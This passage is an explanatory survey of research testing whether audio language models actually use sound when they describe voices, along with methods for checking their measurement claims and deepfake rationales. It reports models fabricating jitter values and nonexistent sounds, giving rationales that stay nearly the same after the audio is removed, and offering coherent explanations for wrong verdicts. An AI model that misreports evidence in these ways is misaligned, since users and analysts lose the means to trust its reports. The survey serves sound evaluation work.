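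*Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?*, by Li and colleagues, reports both kinds of failure. The seven models tested could detect pain from a spoken rating but not from the voice alone, and showing a model 20 labelled clips of the same speaker hardly helped. To test whether the models could hear the relevant properties at all, the team made two versions of each recording of a neutral sentence, which differed greatly in one property. For pitch, they raised one version by eight semitones, lowered the other by eight, and asked which was higher. Three listeners were right 98.7% of the time across five such properties.

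Gemini 3.1 Pro was right every time on pitch and 96% of the time on loudness, but it still couldn't use these properties to detect pain. Qwen2.5-Omni was right 60% of the time on pitch, which is not reliably better than guessing. Yet a formula fitted to its last layers accounted for about half of the variation in pitch level between recordings, so the information had reached the part of the model that produces the answer but had little effect on its answers.

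The team also tried putting measured values into the prompt as text. When Gemini 3.1 Pro received two clips of the same speaker reading the same sentence, one of them in pain, it picked the right clip 52% of the time from the audio alone. Its accuracy rose to 82% when the prompt also included measured values for pitch, loudness and other properties, and to 89% when it received the values without the audio. The benefit seems to depend on having a second clip to compare with, because four other models gained almost nothing from the values when they judged neutral sentences one at a time.

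### Leaving out uncertain values

A model can also leave out what it can't measure. In its written answers, the system that Lin and colleagues trained declined to state the five voice quantities, from F0 to the harmonics-to-noise ratio, for 95% of the mixtures. In the printed example, it gives overlapping speech as the reason, then states all five for the clean version of the same clip. It learned to do this from training descriptions that omitted these quantities whenever voices overlapped for more than half the clip, but it had to detect the overlap from the audio.

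A separate part of the system estimates how far off each value is likely to be. The team set a cut-off on this estimate for each quantity using half of the test data, then applied it to the other half. On the mixtures this removed 26.9% of the values, and the average error fell for all ten quantities. Removing values at random changed the error by at most 0.6%, so the estimates do help identify the less accurate values. Even after the cut, the error ratios for shimmer and for the variation in F0 were still too high, at 1.06 and 1.09. A simple linear method ranked the errors at least as well, so little of the improvement is due to the language model.

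A caveat in an ordinary model's answer is useful only if it marks the figures that are less accurate. This is easy to check with a batch of recordings, since the figures that the model labels as uncertain should have larger errors than the rest. If every answer has the same caveat, it doesn't help readers decide which figures to trust.

### Differences between quantities

The meetings are best for comparing quantities because the instrument and the model work from the same audio. The table shows the highest rank correlation any of the five general models reached with any prompt, alongside that of the system Lin and colleagues trained without any meeting recordings.

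| Quantity | Best general model | Correlation | Trained system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean F0 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Variation in F0 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Shimmer | Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Speaking rate | Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.25 | −0.44 |
| Jitter | Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Harmonics-to-noise ratio | Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Echo | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.08 | 0.78 |

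Gemini did as well on mean F0 as a system trained for the purpose, but it may be doing little more than telling high voices from low ones. The trained system's correlation for mean F0 on clean clips fell from 0.43 to 0.09 within speakers, although the reference in that test covered only the moments when the two voices in the mixture didn't overlap. Nobody has run the within-speaker test on Gemini. A recent model's mean F0 could be roughly right and is worth checking against an instrument, but the evidence doesn't support using it to track small changes in one person's voice.

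The trained system did much better than the general models on jitter and the harmonics-to-noise ratio, so the recordings contain usable information that the general models' figures don't reflect. If one of the general models gives a jitter value with no record of a computation, the value is most likely fabricated. The gap was even clearer for echo, which is a reason to doubt these models' claims about room size.

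Neither kind of system did well on shimmer, and the instrument's shimmer readings are too unstable on short clips to show how much of the error comes from the models. The ten quantities don't include formants, so these results can't support a model's figure for formant spacing.

The trained system's correlation for speaking rate was 0.36 on the mixtures but −0.44 on the meetings, where it tended to give higher rates to the clips that the instrument measured as slower. Similarly, a model that passes all three tests on clean audiobook speech may fail them on phone calls, so the test recordings should resemble the ones that people will ask about.

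## Changing the recording to see whether the claim changes

Many measurement claims contain no numbers, so they can't be scored as a batch. "Jitter in high-frequency regions", for example, gives no value to correlate with Praat's. A reader can still test such a claim by editing the recording and asking the same question again. If the claim is based on the sound, it should change when the relevant part of the sound changes, and stay the same when only something irrelevant changes, such as the volume. The test requires the recording, free audio software and the same model, but no access to the model's internals.

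### Preparing the versions

Each version goes to the model in a new conversation, with the same prompt word for word:

1. The unchanged recording, several times, to learn how much the answer varies by itself.
2. No audio, only the prompt.
3. A transcript instead of the audio.
4. The same words in a different voice, read by another person or a text-to-speech program.
5. The same voice with different words. If the speaker isn't available, another part of the recording on a different subject may do.
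6. The recording with one property changed by a known amount, such as pitch raised by three semitones, which takes 110 Hz to about 131 Hz.
7. The recording with an irrelevant change, such as lower volume.

Five runs of each version are enough to reveal a large difference. If a claim appears in five of the ten answers, all five would be about the original recording by chance only once in 252 times. If it appears in three of the five answers about the original and one of the five about an edited version, the evidence is much weaker, because a gap at least that large in that direction would happen by chance about a quarter of the time.

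Leaving the audio out is better than sending silence, because silence can itself change a model's output (Foo, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*). The prompt should also let the model decline, or the version without audio will push it to guess. The prompts in *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026) ask for the exact reply "The audio does not provide that information" when the answer is missing. This instruction belongs in every version's prompt, since adding it to only one would be another change.

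Praat can raise the pitch without moving the formants. Its command for this has the odd name "Change gender":

```
import parselmouth
from parselmouth.praat import call

sound = parselmouth.Sound("memo.wav")
pitch = sound.to_pitch_ac(pitch_floor=75, pitch_ceiling=300)
old = call(pitch, "Get quantile", 0, 0, 0.5, "Hertz")
new = old * 2 ** (3 / 12)
raised = call(sound, "Change gender", 75, 300, 1.0, new, 1.0, 1.0)
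raised.save("memo_up3.wav", "WAV")
```

Playing the recording faster also raises the pitch, but it moves the formants too. This makes it a useful second edit, because the quantities should respond differently. For an invented speaker, the correct values would be:

| Edit | F0 | Formant spacing | Jitter | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 110 Hz | 1000 Hz | 1.1% | 10 s |
| Pitch raised three semitones | 131 Hz | 1000 Hz | Measure again | 10 s |
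| Played 19% faster | 131 Hz | 1189 Hz | 1.1% | 8.4 s |
| Played backwards | 110 Hz | 1000 Hz | 1.1% | 10 s |
| Volume halved | 110 Hz | 1000 Hz | 1.1% | 10 s |

Jitter is the average difference in length between neighbouring cycles, as a percentage of the average cycle length, so it stays the same when every cycle shrinks by the same proportion. Playing the recording backwards makes the words unintelligible but doesn't change the differences between neighbouring cycles. Measuring each edited file with Praat before sending it would show whether the editing changed the jitter. Raising the pitch, for example, means rebuilding the voice from short pieces, which may smooth away some of the jitter.

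### Reading the answers

| Version | If the claim stays the same | If the claim changes or disappears |
|---|---|---|
| No audio | It came from the prompt or a default | It needs something in the recording, perhaps only the words |
| Transcript only | The words are enough to produce it | It needs the sound, or the model declined because it had no audio |
| Same words, different voice | It follows the words or a default | It follows the voice, the room or signs of synthetic speech |
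| Same voice, different words | It follows the voice or a default | It follows the words, at least in part |
| One property changed | It doesn't follow that property, or only very roughly | It follows the property, if the direction and size are right |
| Irrelevant change | This is what a report of the sound should do | The claim is unstable |

The transcript version catches textual surrogate reasoning, or reasoning from the words instead of the sound.

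Here is an invented case. A man mentions a sleepless night in a voice memo, and a model answers that he sounds tired, with a low pitch of about 110 Hz and "elevated jitter". Five runs of each version give these results:

| Version (invented results) | "Tired" | Stated pitch | "Elevated jitter" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 of 5 | 110–120 Hz | 5 of 5 |
| No audio | 0 of 5 | None | 0 of 5 |
| Transcript only | 5 of 5 | None | 4 of 5 |
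| Same words, read by a well-rested woman | 5 of 5 | 190–210 Hz | 5 of 5 |
| Same man, same evening, reading a weather forecast | 0 of 5 | 110–120 Hz | 0 of 5 |
| Pitch raised three semitones | 5 of 5 | 130–140 Hz | 5 of 5 |

The pitch figure changes with the speaker and rises by about the right amount after the edit, so it depends on the sound, though it still needs checking against Praat. The tiredness and jitter claims depend on the words instead. The model calls a well-rested woman tired when she reads about a sleepless night, but doesn't call the tired man tired when he reads a forecast. It reports "elevated" jitter even in most of the answers based on the transcript, which has no vocal fold cycles to measure. Both claims are transcript inferences, and the jitter claim is also fabricated detail.

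### Scores without the sound

Foo and colleagues examined three benchmarks of audio understanding by giving eight models the questions with and without the recordings. Without the recordings, the models kept an average of 60% to 72% of their accuracy, depending on the benchmark. Some questions give away the answer, such as one that asks for the source of "the moo sound".

Those percentages include lucky guesses. On MMAU, average accuracy fell from 68.6% to 44.6%, but guessing among four options would score 25%. Counting only accuracy above that level, the models kept about 45% of their score on MMAU, 42% on MMAU-Pro and 29% on MMAR. This is still a lot for a test of listening, so a high benchmark score is weak evidence that a model's description of a particular voice came from the sound.

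The team also cut each recording into two to five equal pieces and asked about each piece separately. For about 96% of the questions that needed audio, at least one piece was enough to get the right answer. This figure is probably too high, because someone guessing among four options on five pieces would be right at least once 76% of the time. But cutting up a recording is a good way to test a claim about a particular moment. If a model reports a click, it should do so for the piece that contains the click and not for the others.

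*Beyond the Transcript* (Peng, Nuchged and Yao, 2026) compared original recordings with synthetic readings of their transcripts, one in a male voice and one in a female voice. It tested 19 open models and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 92 tasks. On questions about the recording as a whole, such as the speaker's emotion, the average open model was 9.8 percentage points more accurate with the original than with the synthetic readings, and Gemini was 27.7 points more accurate. On questions about patterns within the recording, such as which word the speaker stressed, the gains were 3.1 points for the average open model and 26.4 for Gemini.

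Some of that advantage could come from other differences between natural and synthetic speech, so the team also measured how much it helped to add the recording to its transcript. The gains were similar: 8.0 and 23.8 points for the first kind of question, and 2.7 and 22.6 for the second. So Gemini 3.1 Pro does use the voice, and much more than the average open model does.

Training can change this result quickly. After extra training on acoustic questions, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's score on patterns within the recording rose from 34.0% to 78.4%, and the advantage of the original recording over the synthetic readings rose from 1.8 to 38.9 points. It is therefore worth repeating the test when the model's version changes.

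### When the words contradict the voice

A speaker's words usually agree with the voice, which makes it hard to tell which one a model used. In *Do Audio LLMs Listen or Read?*, Pang, Chaubey and Soleymani (2026) present VoxParadox, a test with 2,000 synthetic clips in which the words contradict the voice. For example, an elderly-sounding voice claims to be a child, or several speakers say that only one person is talking. The questions are about the voice, and the answer options include both the true answer and the one given in the words.

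Twelve models picked the true answer 15.33% of the time on average and the answer suggested by the spoken words 64.34% of the time. Most of the questions have four options, so the models did worse than random guessing. GPT-4o Audio was right 8.60% of the time and followed the words 81.55% of the time. Guessing could account for some of the 64.34%, because the dataset's page, *VoxParadox* (Pang, Chaubey and Soleymani, 2026), lists two answers that count as following the words in each of the four comparison tasks.

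The averages don't show the large differences between tasks. Audio Flamingo 2 had the best average, 30.85%, with 99% on the speaker's sex and 0% on emotion. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right about the number of speakers 92.5% of the time, but about age only 15%. A model that passes this kind of test for one property may fail it for another.

Pang and colleagues then played the clips backwards, which removed the words but kept properties such as pitch and loudness. Audio Flamingo 3 improved from 17.40% to 38.80%, and its agreement with the words fell from 68.50% to 28.90%. The words had been stopping it from using information it could otherwise use, at least partly. Deliberate contradictions are rare in ordinary recordings, as the team acknowledges, so these error rates don't apply to everyday use.

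Sometimes, though, a speaker's tone contradicts their words, and some of these contradictions matter. Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou tested four current voice systems, including OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. According to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *"Voice AI" is really Text AI with a voice overlay* (2026), all four acted on the words. They ended calls with crying callers who said nothing was wrong, and approved bank transfers that callers had authorised in frightened voices.

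### One version at a time

Sending the original and the edited version together and asking what differs gives the model an easier task, and success at it is weak evidence of how the model handles a single recording.

In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) compared the two methods. They synthesised 189 sentences, each in two contrasting emotions such as anger and sadness, and wrote a fitting reply to each version. When Gemini 3 Pro received one recording and had to choose between the two replies, it was right 55.2% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When it received both recordings and had to match them with the replies, it was right 84.3% of the time. Telling it to pay attention to the speaker's emotion raised the scores to 65.3% and 91.0%. GPT-4o scored close to chance with either method.

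To find out why models failed on single recordings, the team also asked them to name the emotion in the recording and, separately, to choose a reply when told the emotion in text. Gemini 3 Pro chose the wrong reply from the recording 26% of the time, even on items where it could do both of these tasks. A model can therefore recognise something in the voice when asked about it directly but not use it in another answer. Testing a measurement claim therefore means using the original prompt, because a follow-up such as "is the pitch higher in this version?" tests a different ability.

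Some items may have been hard for anyone, since the five human listeners' accuracy ranged from 62% to 100%. The synthetic voices don't seem to explain the failures, because recordings of human actors gave a very similar pattern.

### Questions about sounds that aren't there

A reader can also keep the recording the same and change what the question assumes. *HalluAudio* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes such questions among its 5,720 question-answer pairs, and counts it as fabrication when a model asserts a sound that doesn't exist. Some questions ask whether a clip contains a sound chosen to mismatch it. Kimi-Audio answered only 6.40% of these correctly, but 93.61% of the ordinary questions about whether a sound is present, probably because it answers yes to almost everything. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the opposite pattern, scoring 78.24% on the mismatched questions and 10.12% on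 the ordinary ones.

Either model would look excellent to someone who asked only one kind of question. Zhao and colleagues also found that Gemini 2.5 Flash often refused to answer questions even when the recording contained the answer. So the information may be in the audio even when a model's output states that it isn't.

Yes-or-no questions are easy to score but miss false details in longer answers. For *MISHAP-Bench*, Soi, Segalini and colleagues (2026) wrote 12,000 questions that models had to answer in their own words. The questions were designed to invite false claims, such as how many cat meows are audible in a clip that contains only a doorbell. The ten models made unsupported claims in 36.1% to 74.8% of their answers. Qwen2.5-Omni had the lowest rate, followed by Gemini 3.7 Flash at 36.5%, and MiMo-Audio had the highest.

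Half of those questions concern outside facts, such as who recorded a clip, and the overall rates include them. On questions about what is in the audio, Gemini 3.7 Flash made unsupported claims in 73.6% of its answers about music, 62.6% about other sounds and 9.5% about speech. Because the evidence for the speech clips was a transcript, the speech figure is encouraging only for claims about the words. Describing a voice's acoustic properties is closer to describing music or environmental sounds, because the words don't help.

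A language model judged the answers against written descriptions of the clips, so it may have counted as unsupported some true details that the descriptions left out. Its verdicts closely matched those of human annotators. HalluAudio's own scoring gave much higher hallucination rates than human annotators did on a sample of answers to Zhao and colleagues' questions, partly because it can penalise a model for correcting a false assumption or admitting uncertainty.

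A reader can ask a similar question about a single recording. If only one person speaks in it, the reader can ask how the second speaker's jitter compares with the first's. If the model gives a comparison, its other statements about jitter in that recording deserve little trust.

Soi and colleagues also tried comparing the model's predictions with and without the recording as it writes. At each step, their method makes words less likely if the model would have predicted them without the recording. This lowered Kimi-Audio's overall rate from 50.5% to 32.8%, but Qwen2.5-Omni's only from 36.1% to 35.9%.

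### Relevant and irrelevant changes

A claim that never changes passes every test that uses only irrelevant edits, so a fair test also needs edits that should change the claim. In *TRACE*, Morais, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 ten-second scenes from separate sounds such as barks and slamming doors. They asked five models yes-or-no questions about which sounds occurred, in what order and how many times. Then they changed the scenes, sometimes in ways that shouldn't affect the answer, such as using a different background, and sometimes in ways that should, such as removing a sound, repeating one or reversing the order.

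The models changed their answers in 9% to 20% of cases where the correct answer stayed the same. Where the correct answer changed, they changed theirs in only 23% to 46% of cases. Audio Flamingo Next lost the least accuracy after irrelevant changes, 1.25 points, but responded least often to relevant ones. Qwen3-Omni responded most often to relevant changes and lost the most accuracy after irrelevant ones, 5.62 points.

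The team silenced half-second pieces of each scene and measured how much the model's preference for yes or no changed, to see which moments mattered to its answer. In 67% to 73% of the wrong answers, the sounds in question had more influence than their length would predict, so the models had often used the right moment and misinterpreted it. These influence scores are approximate, and the scenes contain constructed sound effects, so the rates may differ for speech. A model that reports a glitch at 0:14 may therefore be responding to something at 0:14 that isn't a glitch.

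### What the test leaves open

A claimed figure can change with the recording and still be wrong. Suppose a model gives 150 Hz for a voice at 110 Hz, then 178 Hz after the pitch is raised three semitones. The ratio is right, but both figures are wrong. A figure that changes with the recording therefore still needs recomputing. The change also does not prove that a program measured anything, because a rough impression of a voice can rise with its pitch too.

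Editing can add clicks, a metallic tone or other artefacts, and the model may respond to those. A useful control is a copy of the recording with the pitch raised by three semitones and then lowered by three. If the model's answer changes for this copy too, the change in pitch probably isn't the reason. A pitch-shifted recording has been manipulated, so a change in the verdict from "authentic" to "manipulated" may be a correct response to the edit.

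When a claim doesn't change, the edit may have been too small. A model that only sorts voices into low and high could call both 110 Hz and 131 Hz low. Raising the pitch by eight semitones, from 110 Hz to about 175 Hz, would be a fairer test of the word "low", though the larger edit makes artefacts more likely.

Rewording the question many times without changing the recording is not a substitute for these tests, because consistent answers like Rosehill's may only reflect a fixed interpretation of the words. Changing the recording also doesn't show which of the stated reasons produced a verdict. Testing that requires editing the rationale.

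## Testing whether a verdict rests on the evidence it cites

A model that labels a recording "fake" usually gives reasons. Synthetic speech is a good case for testing those reasons because researchers who build a test set know which recordings are fake, so they can tell when a model reaches the right verdict for a bad reason.

The written explanation for a verdict, or *rationale*, raises three questions. Is each stated observation true of the recording? Does it support the verdict? Did the verdict depend on it? Researchers call a rationale *faithful* if the verdict depends on it, so a faithful rationale can still be false. Suppose that a fake recording contains no breaths and that the voice has an Irish accent. Each of these invented reasons for the verdict "fake" fails a different question:

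| Stated reason | True? | Supports "fake"? | Does the verdict depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are no breaths between sentences." | Yes | Yes | No: the verdict stays "fake" when the statement is reversed |
| "The same breath sound repeats four times." | No | Yes | Yes: the verdict becomes "genuine" when the statement is reversed |
| "The speaker has an Irish accent." | Yes | No | Yes: the verdict becomes "genuine" when the accent is changed |

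A reader needs the recording to check whether a statement is true, but only the text and some knowledge of synthetic speech to check whether it supports the verdict. Neither check shows whether the verdict depended on the statement. Testing that requires changing the statement and seeing whether the model's verdict changes.

### Right verdicts, unreliable observations

Nguyen, Fleming and Le (2026), in *SARA*, examined truth and support separately in five open audio language models. They fine-tuned the models on ASVspoof 2019, a standard collection of real and fake speech, and compared verdicts given directly with those that followed written reasoning. The reasoning covered six aspects people mention when judging whether a voice is real: tone and pitch, hesitations, speed, speaking style, signs of life such as breathing, and recording quality.

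| Model | Accuracy, verdict only | Accuracy, with reasoning | F1 on genuine speech, verdict only | F1 on genuine speech, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 92.11% | 97.00% | 72.35% | 87.30% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 98.00% | 98.2% | 91.19% | 91.70% |
| Granite | 99.87% | 96.11% | 99.39% | 78.39% |
| Phi-4 | 97.78% | 96.35% | 89.42% | 83.01% |
| Gemma | 99.89% | 95.63% | 99.52% | 81.95% |

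With reasoning, every model exceeded 95% accuracy. Reasoning helped Audio Flamingo 3, made almost no difference to Qwen2-Audio, and lowered the accuracy of the other three by an average of 3.15 points, a drop that could be due to chance (p = 0.069).

These accuracies look better than they are because most recordings in the standard test set are fake. Xiao and Dang count 63,882 fakes among its 71,237 recordings, so a system that always answered "fake" would be right 89.7% of the time. The F1 scores are more informative because they combine the share of genuine recordings a model recognised with the share of its "genuine" verdicts that were right. With reasoning, Granite's accuracy fell by less than 4 points, but its F1 on genuine speech fell by 21. If a tenth of the recordings were genuine, Granite's figures imply that it labelled roughly 30% of the genuine ones as fake.

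The team tested whether the models could detect the properties described in their outputs by asking them questions about the same six aspects and comparing their answers with those of experts. The best model, Qwen2-Audio, averaged 49.40%. Across the five models, the average was 40.54% on speed and 54.24% on signs of life. These scores are from before fine-tuning, which lowered them by an average of 1.67 points, again possibly by chance.

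A model can give the right verdict on 98% of recordings but correctly answer only half the questions about the properties its rationales describe. It most likely recognises fakes from something in the audio that the rationale doesn't mention. Granite and Gemma gave almost perfect verdicts when they wrote no reasons. But the comparison is indirect because the questions used recordings from other collections, so the scores don't show how many statements in the deepfake rationales were false.

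Models without this special training often get the verdict itself wrong. Xiao and Dang asked six general audio models whether recordings from 16 test sets were genuine. The models' average balanced accuracy ranged from 52.1% to 64.7%, where guessing scores 50%. The best of them, Qwen3-Omni, reached 90.2% on one set but only 51.2% on SpoofCeleb. Even a faithful rationale doesn't make a verdict reliable when the model does little better than guessing.

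### Consistent explanations for wrong verdicts

Nguyen and colleagues measured support as *coherence*. They used a language model to label the comment on each aspect in a rationale as favoring "real" or "fake", and counted the comment as coherent if its label matched the verdict. The model's labels closely matched people's on 100 rationales. But the test is lenient, because it doesn't check whether a comment is a good reason for the verdict. "The background hum suggests synthesis" would count as support for "fake", even though many real rooms have a background hum.

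The team then altered the recordings, either by changing the sound or by rewording the sentences and synthesising them again. Changing the sound produced a wrong verdict 47.4% of the time and lowered coherence by an average of 14.2 points. Rewording produced a wrong verdict 61.7% of the time, but coherence fell by only 3.9 points, which could be due to chance. Asking for reasoning made the models easier to mislead with altered sound, which produced a wrong verdict only 33.6% of the time when they gave the verdict alone.

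Gemma provides the clearest example. For one synthetic voice, rewording produced a wrong verdict every time, yet the share of Gemma's comments that supported the verdict rose from 50.0% to 95.3%. Its explanations therefore looked most convincing when its verdicts were wrong.

A wrong verdict is harder to notice when the rationale agrees with it. If a model describes a robotic tone and then answers "real", a reader can see the contradiction without any equipment. When all six comments agree with the wrong verdict, the reader has to check them against the recording to find the error. The comments look like six separate pieces of evidence, but they may all follow from one mistake, since a model that has already settled on "real" can write six comments to match.

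Contradictions are an unreliable warning. When the sound was altered, contradictory comments became 19.4 points more common in Phi-4's wrong verdicts but 16.8 points less common in Qwen2-Audio's. A program was also trained to identify altered recordings without hearing them, using the model's confidence, its perception scores and the coherence of its rationale. It reached an F1 of 77.59%, but this fell to 53.65% on rationales from models that had learned from a different set of AI-written examples.

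### Editing the rationale

In a *rationale-editing test*, the tester stops the model after it has written its reasons but before it gives a verdict. The tester then edits those reasons, returns them as though the model had written them, and lets the model finish. This is possible with open models, but few chat applications allow it. Pasting an edited rationale into a new message is a weaker substitute, because the model may treat it as the user's opinion.

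Mousavi, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models*, applied four edits from earlier work on text-only models to Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni:

| Edit | What it tests | What a faithful model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off the end of the rationale | Whether the model had already decided | Change more answers as the cut gets longer |
| Insert a mistake and let the model continue | Whether the model follows its own steps | Often change its answer |
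| Replace the words with meaningless filler | Whether writing more text helps, whatever it contains | Often change its answer |
| Reword the text but keep its meaning | Whether the exact wording carries hidden information | Keep its answer |

The questions were multiple-choice and covered speakers, animals, music and other sounds, but not deepfakes. Rewording the rationale left nearly all the answers unchanged. The other three edits changed more answers when they affected more of the rationale. By this test, both models' answers largely depend on the rationales they write.

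The results were much less reassuring when the team replaced the recordings with silence. A language model rated how closely each new rationale matched the original, from 1 (contradictory) to 5 (the same meaning). On the MMAU benchmark, Audio Flamingo 3 averaged 3.65 and Qwen2.5-Omni 3.39. On questions about animal sounds, Qwen2.5-Omni averaged 2.35 because it often responded, correctly, that it couldn't hear anything.

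Some similarity is unavoidable because both rationales answer the same question, but a description of a sound shouldn't stay nearly the same after the sound is removed. These models' answers depended on the rationale, which didn't depend enough on the recording, so a model like this could pass an editing test with an entirely fabricated rationale.

An editing test can also overstate a rationale's importance. Language models tend to continue a text consistently, so a model may follow an edited rationale even if it originally based its verdict on the audio and wrote the reasons to match. The test shows that the text can change the verdict, but doesn't establish that the text produced the original one.

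Before editing, the tester should remove any sentence that gives away the verdict, such as "these signs point to synthesis". Otherwise the model may simply repeat it. Suppose the rationale for "fake" is: "There are no breaths between sentences. The background noise stops in every pause. The speaker sounds about forty." A tester could try these edits:

| Edit | Verdict to expect if the rationale is faithful |
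|---|---|
| Reverse the statements about breaths and noise | "Genuine", or "fake" with less confidence |
| Reverse only the statement about breaths | Possibly still "fake", because the noise still supports it |
| Change "forty" to "sixty" | "Fake" |
| Reword every sentence | "Fake" |

If confidence in "fake" is just as high after the first edit, the verdict probably didn't depend on either reason. If changing the age changes the verdict, the verdict depends on something irrelevant. As with edited recordings, each edit needs several runs.

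### Scoring a rationale without editing it

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) call a rationale *decoration* if it has no effect on the answer, *scaffolding* if it has the structure of an argument but little content, and *reasoning* if it leads to the answer. Their method, ARIA-Rubrics, is meant to tell these apart automatically. They applied it to nine models on two benchmarks of 1,000 questions each. The prompt makes the model write down what it hears, what the sounds could mean, how it weighs the evidence, and its answer.

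ARIA-Rubrics averages six scores. One uses a separate model to compare the sounds named in the rationale with the recording. Two measure whether each part is similar to the part before it and whether it follows from it. Another rates whether the parts have any real content, and another measures how much of the vocabulary relates to sound. The sixth, Reasoning Step Causality, uses a small text-only model to estimate whether each part makes the correct answer easier to predict. It is based on *perplexity*, which is lower when the text is easier to predict. If a part changes the perplexity of the correct answer by Δ, it scores

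1 / (1 + e^Δ).

A part that lowers the perplexity by 2 scores 0.88, while one that changes nothing still scores 0.5.

The team's two examples show why accuracy isn't enough. The model AudSemThinker correctly answered a question about an accent, but its rationale only named the accent and repeated the name, without describing any speech sounds. It scored 0.36 for content. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 0.84 for content and made sensible observations about the recording, but it answered incorrectly because it had learned too little about the sounds of Indian English.

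Reasoning Step Causality tests whether the text helps a different model predict the correct answer, so despite its name, it doesn't test what caused the original model's answer. None of the six scores involves changing the rationale and asking for the answer again. ARIA-Rubrics can therefore identify an empty rationale, but it can't establish that a good one influenced the answer.

This method is also of limited use for checking measurement claims. Comparing text with audio may show whether a recording contains a dog, but is unlikely to distinguish a jitter of 0.9% from one of 1.1%. The vocabulary score rises when the text uses words close in meaning to a list of 417 sound-related terms, whether or not the sounds are in the recording. The team expects the other scores to penalise padding and reports a high correlation with human judgements overall.

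### Measured features and marked regions

Designers can make rationales easier to check by tying them to measurements. The detector built by Chen and colleagues receives two recordings, one known to be genuine and one in question. A program measures features of both and puts the values into the prompt. A language model with about a billion parameters then uses them to write a rationale and give a verdict.

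Training on short rationales raised the detector's accuracy on ASVspoof from 64.9% to 98.7%. On a set that included fakes from two newer speech generators, the same detector scored 47.4%, no better than guessing. After the team added examples from those generators to the training data, the detector scored 95.1%. So a detector that cites measured values can still fail on an unfamiliar kind of fake.

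When the team retrained the detector without the measured features, it gave every recording the same verdict, which suggests that the features were essential for learning from the rationales. However, the printed results for the version without rationales are identical with and without the features. Either the team reprinted the old figures, or the features made no difference to that version. Retraining without the features also doesn't show whether a verdict depends on a particular value. A more direct test would change the pitch value in the prompt, leave the audio alone and see whether the verdict changes.

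A reader can check the quoted values against the prompt, but it is harder to tell whether they support the verdict. Another language model wrote the training rationales after it was given the correct label and instructed to write as if it hadn't seen it, so it could have presented the same pitch value as evidence for either label.

*GRIDEX* (Do, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ties each explanation to a place in the spectrogram, so an analyst can look at the same place and disagree. The system divides the spectrogram into 16 rectangles and picks the three that look most suspicious. It labels each one as speech or non-speech, as low, middle or high frequency, and as a vowel, a consonant or neither. It also adds a sentence about the fault.

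The team compared genuine recordings with copies rebuilt by four *vocoders*, programs that generate a waveform from a compact description of the sound. To get reference answers, they marked the regions where each copy differed most from the original. GRIDEX found 38.6% of the three most altered regions, while random picks would find 18.8%. On nDCG, a score that also rewards putting the regions in the right order, it reached 0.411, against 0.168 for random picks.

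GRIDEX got 33.3% of the labels right when it chose the regions itself and 52.2% when it was given the correct regions. Guessing evenly among the options would average about 39%. Its sentences covered the three labelled properties 88.4% of the time, so they looked complete whether or not they were correct. When GRIDEX chose the wrong regions, it tended to pick the same few, much as other models repeat a typical value.

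GRIDEX only explains recordings that another detector has already flagged, so the verdict can't depend on the explanation. Its output format requires three regions, so if the detector flags a genuine recording by mistake, GRIDEX will still describe three faults. Do and colleagues therefore warn against treating its explanations as independent evidence that a recording is fake.

### A verdict that follows a stated location

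VeriSpoof, the detector built by Xiao and Dang, is the most ambitious of these designs. Every kind of statement in its rationales has a check outside the model:

| Statement | Outside check | Role in the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth, signal-to-noise ratio, level, clipping, digital silence | Measurement of the same waveform | None |
| Noise, echo or compression in the recording | Log of how the researchers processed it | None |
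| *Localisation*: which seconds are synthetic, or "none" | Labels that came with the test recording | Decides it |
| How the synthetic speech was generated | Records of the generator | None under the rule |

The verdict on a recording is "fake" if the rationale lists at least one synthetic stretch, and "genuine" otherwise.

Many of the measured statements were right. VeriSpoof stated the speech level to within 5 dB for at least 95% of recordings, and the signal-to-noise ratio to within 10 dB for 88% to 99%, depending on the test set. It named the correct bandwidth class for 64% to 91%. A 10 dB tolerance allows a tenfold error in the power ratio, so guessing the same value every time might also do well on signal-to-noise ratio.

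Learning to write rationales didn't make the model follow them reliably. When Xiao and Dang replaced the localisation in the rationale with "none", the model still answered "fake" for 42% of recordings from unfamiliar generators. They therefore reversed the localisation in 20% of the rationale training examples and taught the model to write the verdict that should follow, but not the false localisation itself. For example, after "no synthetic segment" it learned to answer "genuine", even if the recording was fake.

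They then tested the model on reversed localisations in wording that it hadn't seen in training. The verdict followed the edit in 99.5% of cases, compared with 73.8% for a model without this extra training. When they instead contradicted the statements about noise level or recording conditions, which are supposed to be irrelevant to the verdict, it never changed.

But the localisation is nearly the same as the verdict. "None" always means "genuine", and for a fully synthetic clip, "synthetic from 0 to 8 seconds" is another way of writing "fake". The 99.5% shows that the model applies the rule almost every time, but not why it judged a particular stretch synthetic, which is what an analyst would most want to know.

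A recording's level and signal-to-noise ratio are the easiest statements to check, because anyone with the recording can measure them, but they can't show whether the verdict rests on the evidence, because Xiao and Dang designed it to ignore them. The localisation does matter to the verdict, but they check it against labels that exist only because someone made the fakes for research, and a disputed voice message has no such labels. A rationale could therefore contain several correct measurements and one wrong localisation, and the correct measurements would make the wrong verdict look better supported.

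Making the verdict follow the localisation also removes a warning sign. If a model writes "synthetic from 3 to 4 seconds" and then answers "genuine", a reader can see the contradiction. VeriSpoof almost never contradicts itself this way, so when its localisation is wrongly "none", it gives a wrong verdict with a consistent explanation.

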